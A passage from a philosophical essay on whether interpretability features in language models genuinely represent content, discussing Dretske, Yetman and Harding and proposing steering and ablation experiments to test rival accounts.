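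Information as Dretske defined it can't by itself account for such errors. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is certain to be so, given the state and certain background conditions. A state therefore can't carry false information, so representing must involve something more, such as a normal role that the state can depart from in a particular case.

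How far the experimenter moves the feature also matters, because a feature pushed far outside its normal range may no longer represent anything. A fuel gauge gives a false reading if someone pushes its needle to "full" when the tank is empty, but a needle bent far past the end of the dial doesn't correspond to any amount of fuel. The bridge feature at ten times its maximum is closer to the second case. Harding similarly warns that an intervention may push activations so far from their usual values that the model behaves strangely.

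It can also be hard to say what counts as an error, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the disjunction problem. If both dogs and foxes activate a representation, it might mean "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "dog or fox" and be right. Similarly, Ronge and colleagues' "references to coffee" feature makes an error when it activates on "coffin" if it represents coffee, but not if it represents the letters "coff". The second interpretation fits the feature's effects better.

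To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about one property, leave information about other properties intact, and check whether performance gets worse in the expected way. If a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent after a singular subject, removing information about number should move it toward an even split between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had also disturbed information about tense. The soprano's words fail this test because garbling them doesn't change whether the glass breaks.

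The reverse experiment tests misrepresentation by correcting the representation and checking whether the behavior improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that representation in the activation should correct the classification. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature, Gemma refused to answer questions about unknown names that it would otherwise have answered. This comes close to such a test, but a stricter version would use only names on which the feature had been wrongly inactive, and would raise the feature no higher than its usual strength.

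Yetman drops the third condition because a map that is accurate only about the highways can still be useful to a driver who stays on them. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behavior related to what the state represents, and that the state play a causal role in that behavior. Yetman thinks the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to qualify, though clamping alone doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on it.

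### Which disagreements experiments can settle

A feature that met these conditions would differ from the soprano's words, but this wouldn't refute Stich. Yetman writes that information itself "plays no causal role"; the state that carries it is the cause. Experiments can still test some implications of the rival accounts.

Dretske's account predicts that changing what a feature tracks during training will change what it later does. Researchers could train two copies of a base model to refuse questions about unknown names. They would leave the unknown-name feature alone in one copy and override it in the other throughout training, so that it was active on a random half of the names. If the feature came to drive refusals only in the first copy, what it tracked would help explain its later effects.

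A comparison across models could test whether content captures a pattern that formal descriptions miss. Researchers would label each feature's content using only the texts that activate it, then predict the effects of amplifying it in models they had not studied. A second team would predict the same effects from the geometry of the activations and weights, without using the labels. If the first team did better, Fodor's laws and Yablo's thin attitudes would gain support. If the second did as well with an equally simple theory, there would be less reason to mention content.

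Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Two models with identical weights respond identically to every probe, ablation and steering experiment, even if one learned from texts about H₂O and the other from texts about XYZ, or if one got its weights from training and the other from a random-number generator. If their states differ in content, the difference lies in their history or surroundings, so no intervention on an activation can reveal it. Experiments also cannot show whether content is a cause when the numbers already guarantee the output, because a defender of the exclusion principle and a follower of Yablo would predict the same text.
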